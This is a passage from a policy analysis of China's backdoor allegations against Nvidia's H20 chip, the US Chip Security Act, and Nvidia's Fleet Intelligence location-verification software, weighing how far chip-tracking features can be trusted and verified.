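Taking the chip apart would require years of microscope time and a design file to compare the images with. Nvidia could have offered that file and its firmware for supervised inspection, but the Chinese engineers would still have had to trust the file. The offer would also have put Nvidia's trade secrets at risk and might have needed permission from the US government.

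The supporting material that the regulator demanded could have narrowed the question but not settled it, because Nvidia had to show that a hidden function did not exist.

### Whether a disclosed check is a backdoor

Supporters of location checks can reasonably reply that a backdoor is secret and bypasses the owner, whereas a location check would be written into law and known to every buyer. They can add that it would report very little. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the legislation, wants exported chips "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to" (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

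The definition seems right, but disclosing the function that the law requires does not rule out additional functions. A mandatory location check gives a chip an official reason to contact an American server, which is good cover for contacting it for other purposes. A buyer who finds an unexplained signing key or outgoing message in an ordinary chip has grounds for complaint, but if the chip has a mandatory location check, the maker can say that both belong to the check.

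In August 2025, days after the summons, Nvidia rejected suggestions that exported chips should have kill switches. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia argued that such features would give hackers a way in and create other weaknesses, and that there was no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor.

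This is a strong argument against a kill switch, because anyone who steals the key or finds a flaw in the circuit can stop the computers. It holds even if the American government is honest, since the attacker may be someone else. The argument is weaker against a location check that only sends answers. An attacker who took over a well-isolated check could probably only falsify a report or leak a position. The two features are separate in principle, but the Chinese regulator named them together, and a buyer who cannot inspect the circuit has no easy way to confirm that it contains only the location check.

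Nvidia also had sales in China to protect, which is a reason to discount its confidence, but not its reasoning. China may also have had mixed motives, since a government that wants its companies to buy Chinese accelerators benefits from doubts about American ones, whether or not those doubts are justified. Chen notes in *For Nvidia* that the summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after the reversal on H20 sales.

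That timing fits a bargaining move, a favour to Chinese chipmakers or a sincere security concern equally well, because the sensible moment to question a supplier is just before a wave of new purchases. Better evidence that security was the main concern would be that the regulator asked Chinese makers the same questions, or named a test that the H20 could pass. If no test could have satisfied the regulator, industrial policy would be the more likely explanation.

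### The Chip Security Act reaches the defence bill

The American bill changed considerably after the summons. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). It would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad within a year of the bill becoming law. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or physical, and the examples include periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site.

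The act could therefore take effect without adding any circuit to a chip, since an inspector with a list of serial numbers might be enough. The toughest option is a location ping, in which the accelerator signals where it is when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The Commerce Department would choose among the options. A Chinese official worried about hidden functions would care far more about whether the department chose an inventory or a ping than about whether the act passed.

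Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a company could prepare for them. If a cloud provider in Malaysia had lent 500 accelerators to a customer in China and knew the date of the audit, it could bring them back for the day. Inspectors who came unannounced would find them missing.

The industry fought the bill. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, but had never put it in writing. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this.

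If Foster's account is accurate, it gives some support to the Chinese regulator's claim that the technology was mature. It does not support the claim that the H20 contained a backdoor, because knowing how to build a location check does not mean that one was hidden in the chip.

By December 2026 the act was close to passing. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that his approval was the last one needed to attach three of the bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. None of the three had become law as of 4 December.

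The other two bills would restrict the trade itself. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would limit sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. China has already lost much of its legal supply. Nvidia has stopped selling its H200 to China, which Washington still allowed there case by case. The company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its latest quarter. A location rule would therefore mostly affect smuggled chips and chips in other countries.

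Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced accelerators. The bill would change the hardware only if the chip itself had to check the licence, as in the off-switch designs described earlier. In that case, the law would require the remote shutdown capability that the Chinese regulator alleged in 2025.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia meanwhile built its own location check. In December 2025 it announced "opt-in" software for managing large groups of accelerators. The product, Fleet Intelligence, is free and open source. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Nvidia said in a May 2026 post that the software could map a customer's accelerators around the world, monitor their health and verify their integrity cryptographically.

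Nvidia's location verification tool estimates a chip's location from data reported by the server and from the delay in communications, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the estimate is accurate to about 20 miles at best. An unexplained network delay of a third of a millisecond can add an error that large. A 20-mile radius covers about 1,260 square miles, which is precise enough to identify the country a chip is in, except near a border, but not the building.

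On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out accelerators) outside the United States, but it gave no starting date. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, the Commerce Department uses the records in its audits, and Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that its products are still there.

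The announcement came the day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress over reports that advanced chips had reached China. Bloomberg called the announcement a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that, two days after that first session, Huang told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

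In November 2026, Fleet Intelligence covered a little over 100,000 accelerators, equivalent to only about 5 to 7 percent of estimated H100 shipments for 2024. A smuggler would not install the software voluntarily. Requiring it helps mainly because a rental company would then have to explain any accelerator that stopped reporting.

Fleet Intelligence does not strictly contradict what Nvidia said in August 2025, because the customer installs the software and can read its code, and it reports on the chip without controlling it. However, a neocloud that must run it to buy chips has less choice than "opt-in" suggested. The open code is also only part of the system. The chip has to supply the cryptographic proof of its identity, and nobody can learn from the published code what else the silicon might do. A customer could therefore check every line and still have all the doubts that China raised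 about the H20.

### An imposed feature and a jointly designed one

China objected to location checks in exported American chips when they were still only a proposal in Congress. The proposal was enough to cast suspicion on Nvidia's H20, although Nvidia said the chip had no such checks. The dispute therefore only partly supports the idea that states distrust a monitoring feature when the other side imposes it but would accept one they had helped design.

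But the dispute involved no jointly designed feature for comparison. China was also reacting to years of export controls and negotiating over trade, so its officials might have criticised the H20 whoever had proposed the check. The proposed feature would also have served only American law. A treaty check would normally give each side information about the other, whereas a Chinese buyer of an H20 would have reported the chip's location and learned nothing in return.

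That last difference may matter more than who designs the feature. International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems from a base in Malaysia, had no reported part in designing Fleet Intelligence. Its vice president for sales, Richard Rudometkin, complained about delays and about rules that "vilify" a region, but told Martin that if promising to use the software helped customers get approval for chips, "we're going to do it". His response shows that people can accept an imposed feature when they get something in return. It is weak evidence about China's attitude, though, because the company had little to fear from the American government.

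Even if Chinese engineers had helped specify a location check, they would still have had to find out what else was in the accelerator, which is the hardest question. Joint design left the same question open for the AVNG, the Russian plutonium detector. To answer it for the H20, Chinese engineers would need sample chips, a design file and an agreed inspection method. Nobody had negotiated any of these, so the dispute is not evidence that such an inspection would fail or that China would refuse one.

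The United States could test part of this question without a treaty by offering to accept location replies from a small separate device that a Chinese company designs and builds. The device would be attached to an unmodified accelerator and checked during occasional visits. This offer would remove the official reason for putting an American tracking circuit in the chip. If China accepted, it probably objected to functions it could not inspect, whereas a refusal would make it more likely that it objected to being located at all. Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials warned Nvidia about tracking features as well as "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", which suggests that they may have both objections.
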